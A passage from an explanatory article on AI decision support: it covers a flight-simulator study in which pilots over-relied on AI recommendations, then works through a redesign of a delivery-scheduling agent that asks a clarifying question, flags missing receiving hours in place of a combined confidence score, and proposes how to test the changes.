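Only the pilots with recommendations alone overlooked the traffic significantly more often than those without AI. Each group had only eight pilots, so the difference between six and four could easily be chance and is weak evidence that hints are safer than recommendations. The time saved with recommendations alone also fell just short of statistical significance.

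The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only the information in the table. Six of the eight who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic, which suggests that explaining a system's limits at the start may not be enough. A reminder beside the recommendation that the AI had not considered traffic might have worked better, though the study did not test one.

The hints also caused a problem by marking slightly wet runways at Berlin in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runways as harmless, but many who saw the red marks found them hard to ignore, and some considered Hanover instead. Hints can therefore steer decisions as recommendations do, and they also need to distinguish real problems from harmless ones.

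Several pilots suggested that the system show recommendations only after the pilots had reached their own decision. Zhang and colleagues note that in earlier work such measures reduced overreliance but made systems less pleasant to use. Zhang concludes in a later thesis that recommendations can help but should come towards the end of the process. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, extend the argument to language models. SERA, the assistant that asked what people still needed to know and never recommended an option, already resembled this kind of support. Such support seems best suited to people who know the task and have time to prepare. In the simulator, preparation helped most in the medical emergency and little when Hamburg closed, because the pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing.

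### A delivery schedule before and after

Suppose a dispatcher at a furniture shop has 18 deliveries planned for tomorrow and asks an agent to add a clinic's order to the morning run. The agent replies that it has updated the schedule and includes the line "Confidence: 72%".

The shop delivers to two clinics, and the agent is 90% sure that the dispatcher means the one on Park Road. The order doesn't give that clinic's receiving hours, so the agent estimates an 80% chance that it will accept a delivery at 11:20. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. The dispatcher can't work out the two estimates from this score or tell whether it refers to the clinic or to the whole day, so she may ignore it or waste time rechecking all 19 stops.

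In the redesigned version, the agent first asks which clinic she means. A trip to the wrong one would waste £60, so even a 10% risk justifies a question that takes a few seconds to answer. She chooses Park Road, which removes one of the two doubts.

The agent then describes the change. The clinic is now the fourth stop for van 2, at 11:20, and the school has moved from 11:15 to 13:30. The software takes these details from the saved route. If the dispatcher knows that the school needs its tables before lunch, she can see the problem at once, even though the agent had no doubt about that part of the plan.

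The agent says that the order doesn't list the clinic's receiving hours, instead of giving a score. It gives the clinic's phone number and offers an afternoon slot in case the morning is impossible. A 20% chance of a wasted £60 trip costs £12 on average, while the call costs about £2 of her time.

The agent gives no such warning for the other 18 stops. In the shop's records, deliveries fail 20% of the time when the order doesn't list receiving hours and 2% when it does, so missing hours are a useful signal. The agent also calculates a confidence figure for traffic, but vans have been late about as often when that figure was high as when it was low, so the redesign leaves it out.

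After the dispatcher answers a question about the clinic, she may assume that everything about that stop is settled. A separate program therefore checks the stop against the order. The agent also shows her one requirement that her answer didn't cover, a van with a tail lift, next to the equipment list for van 2. This change has the least evidence to support it.

If a van broke down, the agent could support her reasoning instead of presenting a finished plan. It could show which customers have fixed hours and which loads fit the remaining van, let her draft a route, and only then compare her route with its own. On an ordinary day, this would probably take more time than it was worth.

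To test the redesign, the shop could have dispatchers replay past days where it knows which plans failed. It would count the bad plans they approved and the good ones they held up, and record how long they took. It should add the changes one at a time, because the experiments tested them separately and on different tasks. Changes that each help alone could compete for the dispatcher's attention when combined.
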